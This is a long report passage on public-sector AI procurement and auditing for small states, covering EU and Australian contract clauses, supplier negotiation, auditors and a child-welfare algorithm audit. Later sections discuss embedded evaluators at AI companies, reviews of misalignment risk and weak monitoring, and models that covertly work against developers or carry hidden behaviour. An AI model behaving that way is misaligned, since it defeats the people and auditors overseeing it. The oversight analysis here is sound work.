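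The light version, which the European Commission has also issued in Swedish as *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025), has no audit article. It leaves out site visits, staff interviews, repair deadlines and the right to publish an audit's conclusions. It also omits the requirements for a quality management system and a formal assessment before delivery, and the optional terms on public registers of AI systems. The buyer still gets the documentation and the logs, and still has the right to demand proof of compliance and to have the supplier test the system in the buyer's own environment.

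The light version is stricter in one respect, because it requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, while the full version makes this help optional. A benefits office would do well to start from the full version, include the options for explanations and live logs, and add its own terms on notice and flow-down.

A small buyer should also read the clauses themselves rather than rely on summaries. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* compares the two versions article by article and is useful for navigating them, but it describes the audit right as available "at any time during the term". The clauses actually set a yearly limit, with an exception for substantial modifications.

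### An empty shell?

The procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". His main example is that the supplier promises an appropriate level of accuracy, but the annex meant to specify that level contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annex on robustness and cybersecurity is nearly as bare. The March 2025 update fixed neither problem.

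Somebody has to fill in the annexes to the model clauses. A buyer could refer to technical standards, negotiate with the supplier, or ask bidders to propose their own levels. Sanchez-Graells argues that the buyer becomes a "rule-taker" in each case. Many of the technical standards did not exist when he made this argument, and he expects them to protect the public poorly. Only a few skilled and well-funded buyers could write good annexes, and they would hardly need model clauses. The others may believe they have dealt with the risks of AI because they attached the right document.

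He makes a similar point about the Society for Computers and Law's model clauses, which rely heavily on the phrase "Good Industry Practice". A supplier can accept wording that favours the customer and then make it meaningless when the parties define that phrase. But these clauses give the customer a useful right that the EU's clauses lack, the right to have the supplier restore an earlier version of the system if the current one malfunctions.

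Model clauses can give a weak buyer a starting point. Even Sanchez-Graells concedes that they help settle who must do what and when, which is much of what a small office needs. They may also make the buyer's requests seem more familiar to suppliers. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the EU text is fast becoming a reference for private companies that buy AI.

His objection is also weaker for accuracy than for security. The benefits office can fill the blank accuracy annex with its acceptance test, including the pass marks and scoring method. He is right that the office wouldn't know what to write about resistance to manipulated training data or hostile inputs, which belongs in the other annex. It would have to borrow that wording from a larger government.

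Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. That would relieve individual offices of the hard choices. But in a small state, the authority would have to recruit from the same few technical staff as every other regulator.

### Australia's more detailed contract

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract rather than a set of clauses to attach to one. It is more than 170 pages long and has separate AI terms for off-the-shelf products and for products that the seller adapts or builds.

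| Subject | EU, high-risk version | EU, light version | Australian template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yearly, and in relation to a substantial modification | No audit article | Premises and records, after reasonable notice |
| Logs | Handed over at the end; live access optional | The same | Access throughout the contract |
| Model changes | New assessment after a substantial modification | Updated documents after a substantial modification | Approval before a change that breaks agreed requirements |
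| Data location | Left to other terms | Left to other terms | In Australia unless the buyer agrees otherwise |
| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | The same | Immediate stop that the buyer can operate |

Under the approval right, the seller may use only a model that the buyer has approved, but must ask again only before a change that would break the agreed requirements on matters such as country of origin, ownership and the location of data. A new version from the same developer in the same data centre might meet all three, so the seller might not have to ask before switching to it. The office can prevent this by adding the exact version to the list of requirements.

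Several other terms suit a buyer without specialists. The buyer may do its own testing and monitoring of the system. Under an optional warranty, updates must not harm the system's performance, so a worse score on the repeated acceptance test is evidence of a breach. The seller must report actual or suspected incidents immediately. The national Auditor-General can use the general audit rights directly, so a small ministry doesn't have to conduct every inspection itself. On request, the seller must identify the companies in its supply chain, and the buyer can order it to stop using one of them.

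The template still leaves hard choices to the buyer. The seller's duties on logging and explanations depend on "best industry practice", much like the British clauses that Sanchez-Graells criticises. Many of the AI records an auditor would want, including risk and bias assessments, are optional. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), on a related set of AI clauses from March 2025, stresses that buyers must adequately state what they need in writing, particularly because AI purchases are so technical.

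Copying the template can also leave a buyer with broken cross-references. Buyers are supposed to keep one of its two sets of AI terms and delete the other, but several clauses in the off-the-shelf set refer to clause numbers in the set for adapted products. A small state that kept only the off-the-shelf set would have an approval procedure that refers to missing clauses. A lawyer could fix this in an hour once someone noticed it.

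### What will suppliers accept?

The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) describes the Australian government's AI clauses as "quite buyer friendly" and expects sellers to ask for changes, because the clauses barely address the buyer's own role in training a system and choosing its data. A country of half a million people has less bargaining power than Australia, so it can't expect a supplier to accept the same clauses unchanged.

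The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to know what suppliers can feasibly agree to on issues such as transparency and accuracy, because unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For an off-the-shelf product, it suggests comparing the buyer's needs with the supplier's standard licence and focusing on the differences. It also recommends short, clear contracts, advice that is hard to follow with a 170-page template.

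One such difference over data is likely to be the 30-day storage rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company applies its rule to very many customers and has little reason to make an exception for one benefits office. If the servers are abroad, the office would have to allow this storage in its contract, find a host with different terms or choose another model.

The office should check whether the supplier can change its terms by posting a new version online, how much notice it gives before retiring a model, and whether that notice goes to the office or only to the product company. It should also check for any ban on reverse engineering, publishing performance figures or trying to defeat safeguards. A broad ban could cover part of an adversarial test, so the office should get written permission before starting the test.

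Large suppliers often offer buyers a certificate from an outside auditor instead of an audit visit. A security certificate can show that a company follows its own procedures for passwords and backups, but it is not evidence that the assistant gets housing claims right.

Suppliers refuse audit visits partly because of cost. If a thousand customers each asked for one audit a year, and each audit took five days of staff time, the product company would need about 23 people who did nothing else. An email about a coming model change costs almost nothing per customer. The office should use its limited influence to get notice of model changes, version names, permission to test, incident reports and exit rights, and accept a shared audit report for most of the rest.

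To make leaving a contract easier, a handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a short first term, renewal based on results, and a right to terminate on 60 to 90 days' notice. The buyer should own all its data and any custom code, and should pay for a trial before full deployment. A paid trial gives the office time to run its acceptance test while the supplier still wants the larger order. The handout also advises against naming particular models in the call for bids, so that more companies can compete. The office can still write the winning product's exact model version into the final contract.

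### Purchases that never reach a negotiation

All these rights depend on somebody negotiating a contract, but governments also acquire some AI through the software updates and informal choices that UNDP described. Low prices make this easier because American cities, like most governments, commonly let a department buy below a set value without a tender. Free trials fall below any such limit, and twenty AI subscriptions at $25 a month each would cost $6,000 a year, which may well fall below it too.

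AI features added through updates are harder to catch because they involve no new purchase. A ministry may have bought a document system in 2022 that later gains a button for summarising case files. The original contract contains nothing about AI models, and the first employee to press the button may have to accept new terms on the ministry's behalf.

Under the Australian template, any extra terms that a seller makes users accept by clicking "I agree" have no effect, and the ban on sending data abroad still applies. techpartner.news' *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* reports that the agency has also strengthened the AI terms for products with AI features in its government-wide arrangement for buying software and cloud services. Both buyers and sellers had asked for clearer obligations.

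Neither measure covers a civil servant who pastes a claimant's letter into a personal AI account. A small government can reduce these gaps with ordinary office rules. It can send every AI purchase to one named official, whatever the price, and have IT staff keep new AI features switched off until that official approves them. Once a year, it can ask each software supplier which models its products use and where those models run. When an old contract comes up for renewal, the official can add the terms on notice, logs and data.

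### Where could bargaining power come from?

The office has the most influence before it chooses a winner. If two product companies are competing, it can award points for notice periods, live logs and access for auditors, and let each company decide how much to offer. This works less well for the underlying model, since both products may run on the same one.

A **framework contract** lets a government negotiate once and every ministry order on the same terms, as Australian agencies do through their software and cloud arrangement. Twelve ministries with 50 users each are more attractive to a vendor than one office with 50. A framework also gives small purchases a proper contract without a new tender each time.

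Countries can also use **joint purchasing**, as small Caribbean states already do for medicines. Eleven countries of half a million people each would still total only 5.5 million, so the extra sales may not sway a leading developer. Convenience is the better argument, since the supplier would deal with one set of terms, one audit and one contact instead of eleven. The countries would have to agree on a governing law and a lead buyer, and each would still need an acceptance test for its own rules and languages.

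Development funders can make audit rights a condition of paying for a project. Lenders such as the World Bank already reserve the right to inspect contractors' accounts and records on projects they finance, mainly to detect fraud. A funder could also require notice of model changes and access to logs, and a supplier may find it harder to refuse a condition that applies to every bidder. But funders also want projects to finish on time, and might drop the condition if the only credible supplier objected.

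**Terms that a larger buyer has already won** are a small buyer's easiest source of influence. The Australian template is public, and it allows agencies to publish their signed contracts on the government's tender website. A small Pacific state could look for a contract with the same supplier and ask for the same clauses. The supplier could still say that this customer isn't worth the trouble, but it could no longer plausibly argue that the clauses are impossible. The state would have to replace the references to Australian privacy and archive laws and have someone to receive each report the clauses require.

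### Enforcing a promise against a company abroad

Suppose the product company switches models without notice, and the office's next test finds more new errors than chance would explain. The office has good evidence that performance changed, and the logs may show when the model changed, but it still needs a way to make somebody pay or repair the fault.

The contract has to state which country's law applies and who settles disputes. The EU clauses leave out these terms, as well as liability, because they are meant to be attached to a fuller contract. A judgment from the office's own courts may be of little use if the supplier has no property in the country. An arbitration award is usually easier to enforce abroad, since more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention on recognising such awards, but arbitration can easily cost more than a small contract is worth. An order also doesn't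 guarantee access to the evidence, as Kenya's Supreme Court found when it ordered election servers to be opened in 2017.

Remedies that the office can use by itself are more practical. The Australian template has sellers invoice monthly in arrears by default, and lets the buyer withhold a disputed amount until the parties settle the dispute. A purchasing officer can withhold payment without a foreign lawyer. The contract could also let the office deduct a fixed sum for every unannounced model change, so that it wouldn't have to prove how much harm each one caused. These remedies don't work with a free product, because there is no payment to withhold or reduce.

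The reseller is the easiest company to bring a claim against because it is local and signed the contract. The Australian template keeps the seller fully responsible for the service even when the buyer has approved the underlying model. But a small reseller may have no power over the developer, and a large claim could bankrupt the reseller without affecting the developer. The office should check whether the reseller has insurance and ask the product company to sign the most important promises directly.

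Another government's orders can override some of the seller's promises. The Australian template requires the seller to report any foreign government's request for the buyer's data and redirect the request to the buyer. If the law in the seller's country forbids disclosing the request, the seller can't obey both the law and the contract. An order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 would override a promise of continuous service, and the supplier would probably not owe damages for obeying it. The contract can still entitle the office to a refund and the right to leave immediately. A 90-day exit period doesn't help when the service is cut off in one evening, so the office should also have the reseller deliver a weekly copy of its logs, instructions and documents in a format that another product can read.

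## Who can audit on a small state's behalf?

The benefits office can reserve the right to send any examiner it chooses, but it still has to find one. A good examiner would be independent of the supplier, have enough access to answer the office's questions, charge a price the state can afford, and know the country's rules and languages, but no available candidate meets all four criteria.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Cost to the state | Relevance to local use |
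|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditor | Depends on who pays and what else the firm sells | Whatever the contracts allow | Full fees | Good, if the office sets the questions |
| Nonprofit evaluator of leading models | Fairly high, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Deep, on the company's terms | Nothing for published reports | Low |
| Larger state's AI institute | Independent of the supplier, but not of its own government | Deep for open weights; by agreement for closed models | Nothing for published reports | Low, except for tests in local languages |
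| National audit office | High | The government's own files, staff and decisions | Mostly salaries it already pays | High |
| University | Varies with its funding | Usually black-box | Low to moderate | High for a local one |
| Body shared between states | Depends on its host and funders | Whatever its members' contracts allow | A share of the total | Moderate |

The evaluators who get the most access inside a developer have no reason to know about housing claims, so the office will probably need more than one examiner.

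### Commercial auditors

Most commercial auditors of AI work in a few rich countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 British government count of 524 firms selling AI assurance, meaning products and services for checking AI systems. Only 84 of them specialised in it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of working systems over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

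The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one counts firms and the other counts published reports. A firm can also sell testing software or advice without ever having audited a government system. In a survey of the field that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. A purchasing officer should therefore ask each bidder which similar systems it has audited and which of its staff did the work.

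Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the gap more on a lack of paying customers than on a lack of skill. They want the development banks and charities that fund AI projects to require independent evaluation. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations and would gain from this requirement, but its record fits their argument. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit an AI system in Brazilian hospitals, and the German development agency GIZ worked with it on thirteen lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific. A ministry that can't afford a foreign auditor could ask the project's funder to pay for one.

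Whoever pays for an audit often controls the report. Eticas completed two other audits of national systems in Latin America, and neither report has been published. If the supplier pays, the auditor knows it may lose the next job if its report is harsh. The office would do better to choose the auditor itself, even when a funder pays, and to set the publication date in the contract before anyone knows the result.

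A commercial firm suits a short, well-defined job that the office's own staff can't do, such as adversarial testing of the assistant. For this testing, the firm would need a test account, invented claimants and written permission from the product company, but no access to the weights.

### What a certificate covers

The certificate a supplier offers in place of an audit may be for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certification company approved by an accreditation body examines the supplier's procedures and issues the certificate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the certificate covers the organisation's governance processes and documentation, not the behaviour of any system in use.

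For the benefits assistant, such a certificate would be evidence that the product company has an orderly way of assessing risks and keeping records. This has some value because a company with no record of its model changes can't give notice of them.

The office should check who holds the certificate and which products it covers. A reseller might present the model developer's certificate even though the product company, which wrote the assistant's standing instructions, has none. Requiring a certificate could also shut out local firms, even those with good assistants, because nearly all the recognised accreditation bodies, the certification companies they approve and the organisations certified so far are in the global North.

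### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes much deeper audits of the companies that develop the leading models. Independent experts would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence readers should place in the conclusions.

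At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think the most advanced developers should reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require progressively stronger evidence, and neither is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

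No audit currently available to a ministry can therefore rule out deliberate deception by a developer. This matters most for hidden behaviour, the last of the office's five risks. A supplier that planted such behaviour would presumably also lie about it, so even a very good AAL-2 report would leave some doubt.

Other parts of the proposal fit a small buyer's needs better. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit of the model the office bought in March would then lapse when the developer replaced the model in June. They also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchase contracts, with stricter ones for areas such as health and defence. A country of half a million people can't make a developer undergo a new audit, but it can ask every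 bidder for existing audit reports on the exact model version and award points for them.

The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate leading models, so some of them would benefit if governments required such audits. But the paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

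### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic went further, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six-person team has workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

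The METR team is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the state and have legal authority to enter, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does.

METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and it depends on their cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected how it designed the assessment.

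Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is harder to call independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A month after announcing the partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. It had already conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

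OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

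*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, sets out the terms for six weeks of work from early December 2026, by staff whom OpenAI must approve. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see some of OpenAI's internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

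OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A small buyer could ask any auditor it hires for the same disclosures, because a list of refusals is easy to read without technical training.

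Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

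Outsiders worked under even narrower terms when they investigated a 2026 security incident at OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. No other outsiders investigated. The incident also fell outside California's reporting law, which covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

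### What confidential evidence changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reader can learn from evidence the public never sees. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers hadn't intended. The METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, as METR did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

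Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

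Deeper access brought heavier redaction. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the information could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they know how much of the assessment rests on it.

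An auditor can find some faults without special access or expertise. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of models automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence. Any competent auditor could compare a survey with its summary if the company provided both.

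### How much of this can a ministry use?

These evaluations mostly concern dangers to the whole world. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It concludes that the risk was low, but that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are of little use to a benefits office, because its assistant could be safe by this measure and still get the income limits wrong in a minority language.

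Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closer to addressing hidden behaviour, because Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions. But a foreign ministry also has to worry about behaviour that the developer intended or that the developer's government asked for. A model trained by its developer to favour its home country would not be working against the developer, so it could pass Apollo's assessment.

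The evaluators also may not be studying the model that the office uses. METR's first task at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz reports that METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. The benefits assistant may run on an older, cheaper model that none of the four assessors has examined.

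A ministry can still use the reports as evidence of how reliable a developer's statements are. The developer that writes its own risk report also tells customers how it handles their data and when it changes its models. If evaluators repeatedly find that a developer overstates its safeguards, the ministry has a reason to ask for logs and version records instead of accepting a letter of assurance. A good record would be weaker evidence, because some teams in a large company may be less careful than others.

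Evaluators who already work inside a developer could also check things that no single small customer can, such as whether customers in every country get the same weights under the same product name, and whether the company deletes business data after 30 days. One such check would serve thousands of public offices. OpenAI's four assessors haven't included such checks in their announced aims, but small states could jointly ask the evaluators and the companies to add them.

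Small states would probably have to help pay for outside audits. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Free advice has limits, but repeatable tests would help because a ministry could keep running them on its own product after the evaluators leave. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

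### Another state's AI institute

Larger states' institutes have skilled staff and, for some closed models, access that a small customer would never get. But the institutes choose models and risks that matter to their own governments, and a small state can't order them to examine a benefits assistant.

If the ministry relies on such an institute, it no longer has to trust the supplier, but it does have to trust another government's experts, whose work it can't check either. This is a serious objection when the concern is hidden behaviour. If an American model contained something that served the US government, CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, might not look for it or might not be free to publish it.

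Relying on another party instead of the supplier can still help a buyer, because that party may have less reason to lie about the particular question. A supplier may lose sales if it admits to poor results in Kiswahili, but a British institute loses nothing by publishing them. Findings that go against the publisher's own interest also deserve more weight, so a foreign buyer would have good reason to believe CAISI if it reported a serious weakness in an American model.

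The buyer can also compare different institutes' findings. Suppose each of two institutes has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious fault or keeping quiet about it. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in twenty-five. If they share methods, staff and political interests, the chance stays close to one in five. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, so a buyer should count their report as little more than one opinion. A result from a country outside their alliances would add more evidence, even if its institute were smaller.

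A ministry that sends its AI assistant to a foreign institute for testing also shows another government which system it runs and where the weaknesses are. This may not matter for a system that handles housing letters, but it would for police or border systems. The ministry could instead ask the institute for its method and have its own staff or a local university carry out the test.

### The state's own audit office

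Almost every country has a supreme audit institution, a national office that examines public spending and administration. It usually has the legal power to see ministries' records, and it doesn't depend on the ministry that bought the system. Its auditors can find out who approved the benefits assistant, whether anybody tested it first, and whether the reseller sent the incident reports it promised. They have no automatic right to enter a foreign developer's offices, so the purchase contract has to give them access to the supplier's records.

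The largest recent example is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices. It brought together the offices of twelve countries, including Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and North Macedonia. Israel's office led the work, and Lithuania's has published a copy of the report. Audit offices usually examine only their own governments, so in a parallel audit each office asks the same questions at home and they compare the answers.

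The offices voted to cover nine topics, including budgets, information security, staff and language technology, and wrote more than 92 questions about them. Some questions called for a yes or no, some for a number and others for a longer answer. The team grouped the longer answers under common terms so that it could compare countries. The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and included ten joint meetings. Not every office got an answer to every question.

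All twelve countries reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside companies for cloud services. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All had an oversight body, but only about half had published AI guidelines. Ministries tended to focus more on measuring whether AI saved time than on service quality or model performance. Most countries were developing language technology for their own languages, usually with outside suppliers. EUROSAI recommends that governments make those suppliers clearly responsible for monitoring, documentation and updates.

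The audit examined whether governments were prepared for AI, not whether particular systems gave the right answers. It's still useful to the benefits office, because many failures start with unclear responsibility or missing records, which ordinary auditors are good at finding. But the comparison depends on what governments reported about themselves, and countries define terms such as "AI budget" differently. The audit also took twenty months, long enough for a supplier to replace its model several times.

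An audit office can test the system more directly with an outcome audit, which checks a sample of real decisions and their consequences without examining the model. For the benefits assistant, auditors could draw 300 closed cases and have experienced caseworkers decide them again. The auditors could then find out whether any family had lost its home because of a wrong refusal. Auditors already make similar checks on pension payments and tax refunds.

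Other audit offices have started related work. Norway's office audited the central government's use of AI and presented the work at one of the meetings for the parallel audit. The 2026 issue of the European Court of Auditors' journal on AI includes articles from the Estonian, Dutch and Czech offices. In its editorial, Gaston Moonen asks who has the reputation, capacity and ability to review what AI systems produce (ECA Journal (2026)).

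Several articles in the same issue concern auditors using AI in their own work, and the meetings for the parallel audit included introductions to AI tools. Using these tools could create a new dependence. If the audit office checks the assistant's letters with the same foreign model that wrote them, it may repeat the model's mistakes. People should read the case files themselves for at least part of the sample.

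### Universities

A university can supply the skills that an audit office lacks, especially statistics and programming. The University of Buenos Aires audited a system that an Argentine province used to predict teenage pregnancies, working from the system's published method. In Chile, a laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has worked with public agencies to assess more than a dozen of their models since 2021, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The laboratory publishes case summaries rather than full audit reports. Indian researchers have tested commercial face and speech recognition services with the same access as any customer.

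These examples suggest that an academic team working independently can publish what it likes but sees little of the system. It would see more by working with the agency, though it might have to publish less. The benefits office can improve on both arrangements by giving researchers its logs and anonymised case files under an agreement that guarantees publication after a short period for correcting errors.

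A small country may have only one university with the necessary staff, and that university may also work with suppliers. The University of Malta, for example, developed the course for the country's ChatGPT offer. Its researchers could still audit OpenAI's products, but they would need to disclose this connection and any grants or free computing from the companies they examine. A student project ends when the student graduates, so the office should keep the test cases and code itself.

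### Sharing an auditor between states

Small states have already begun to pool advice. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States through the Digital Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes. Before the launch, The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* reported that the playbook would cover the design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems under small states' constraints. Rajah & Tann's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists testing tools, existing regulations, digital literacy and international partnerships among its contents, and describes it as a living document that members can add to.

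*Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the playbook as a compilation of best practices from different parts of the world. An official can use the playbook to learn how Mauritius or Rwanda approached a similar problem, but the benefits office would still need somebody to test the product and question the supplier.

The international network of AI institutes offers more practical help, including two joint exercises in local languages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the global South. They criticise the institutes for concentrating on the dangers of frontier models and having no mandate to monitor systems in use. This is a little too harsh given the language exercises, though neither exercise examined a product that a government had bought, or decisions about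 real people.

So far, regional bodies have mostly provided strategies and money. The African Union has an AI strategy for its 55 members, and a 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and AI companies. The Inter-American Development Bank has come closer to auditing. It commissioned the Brazilian hospital audit and had Eticas design an ethics screening for AI projects proposed for funding during the pandemic, which later became a permanent internal tool. A borrowing country benefits from such checks without hiring anyone, but the bank decides which projects to examine and may have its own reasons to want them to succeed.

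For national audit offices, EUROSAI's method is probably the easiest to copy. Its questions are public, and the Pacific and the Caribbean also have regional organisations of audit offices. Eleven small countries could each sample the same number of benefit decisions, use the same scoring rules and compare the results, while each kept its claimants' files at home.

Small states could also jointly employ a few specialists. If five people each cost $150,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be $750,000, or about $68,000 for each of eleven countries. The team could monitor model changes, run adversarial tests and read suppliers' technical documents for all eleven. Each country's caseworkers would still write the test cases.

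Such a team would face the same questions about independence as any other auditor. Its host country might influence its staff, and a supplier might offer it free computing or training. Confidentiality could be a bigger problem than either. If one ministry's contract forbids the team to share test results, and the team finds a serious fault in that ministry's assistant, it may be unable to warn the ten others that use the same product. So all the members' contracts would need to include the same permission to share results before the team starts work.

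## What have audits of AI in public services found?

A small state has few published audits from other countries to learn from. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across the global South, and only roughly ten to fifteen of them meet a strict definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The published cases are concentrated in a few Latin American countries and India. None of the three academic audits in India examined a system that a government was running.

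Much of this evidence comes from the two researchers' organisation, Eticas, which sells audits, so their paper is likely to dwell on cases where an audit found something. It still contains some of the most detailed figures available, and readers can check some of them with simple arithmetic. National and provincial audit offices, which do not sell audits, provide a useful comparison.

### A child-welfare model with a score of 0.94

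Between 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a system that a Latin American government used to decide which children its local childhood offices should look at first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the country, because the work was confidential. The model used data on 3.9 million children, with 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, education records and criminal records. Every month it scored the children for risk, and offices in the pilot municipalities received alerts about those in the top 5 percent.

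The model's reported AUROC was 0.94, so it would rank a random child who became a case above a random child who didn't 94 percent of the time. But a childhood office receives a list of children, so it needs to know how many cases the list includes and how many it misses. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model caught 73 percent of the cases.

About 3 children in every 1,000 were cases. The table shows the resulting numbers for an area with 100,000 children, assuming that the 73 percent applies when the system flags exactly the top 5 percent.

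| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The model is far better than chance, since 5,000 children picked at random would include only 15 cases. But only about 1 in 23 flagged children is a case, and a caseworker who checks only flagged children will miss 81 of the 300 cases. Quoting the model's accuracy would hide both problems, because it classifies 95.1 percent of the children correctly, while a useless model that flagged nobody would get 99.7 percent right.

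The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't reflect the 4,781 false alarms because AUROC doesn't depend on how common cases are. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of cases inflates the figure, which isn't strictly correct. An official can draw up the same table for any system that flags people, after asking the supplier how common the cases are, how many people the system flags and what share of the cases it catches.

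A more serious problem was the definition of a case. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but users understood the score as the child's risk of suffering a violation of their rights. Of five candidate targets, the developers had chosen the one the model could predict best. Many children suffer severe abuse without entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the case never reaches the agency. The model therefore gives higher scores to children who resemble those the agency separated in the past, and the 81 misses don't include children the agency overlooks.

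The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents from the training data, but the system scored both groups anyway. Indigenous children received higher scores than others even though the model had no variable for indigenous status, and leaving that variable out made the difference harder to monitor. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. This could reflect real danger or the agency's habit of watching the same families.

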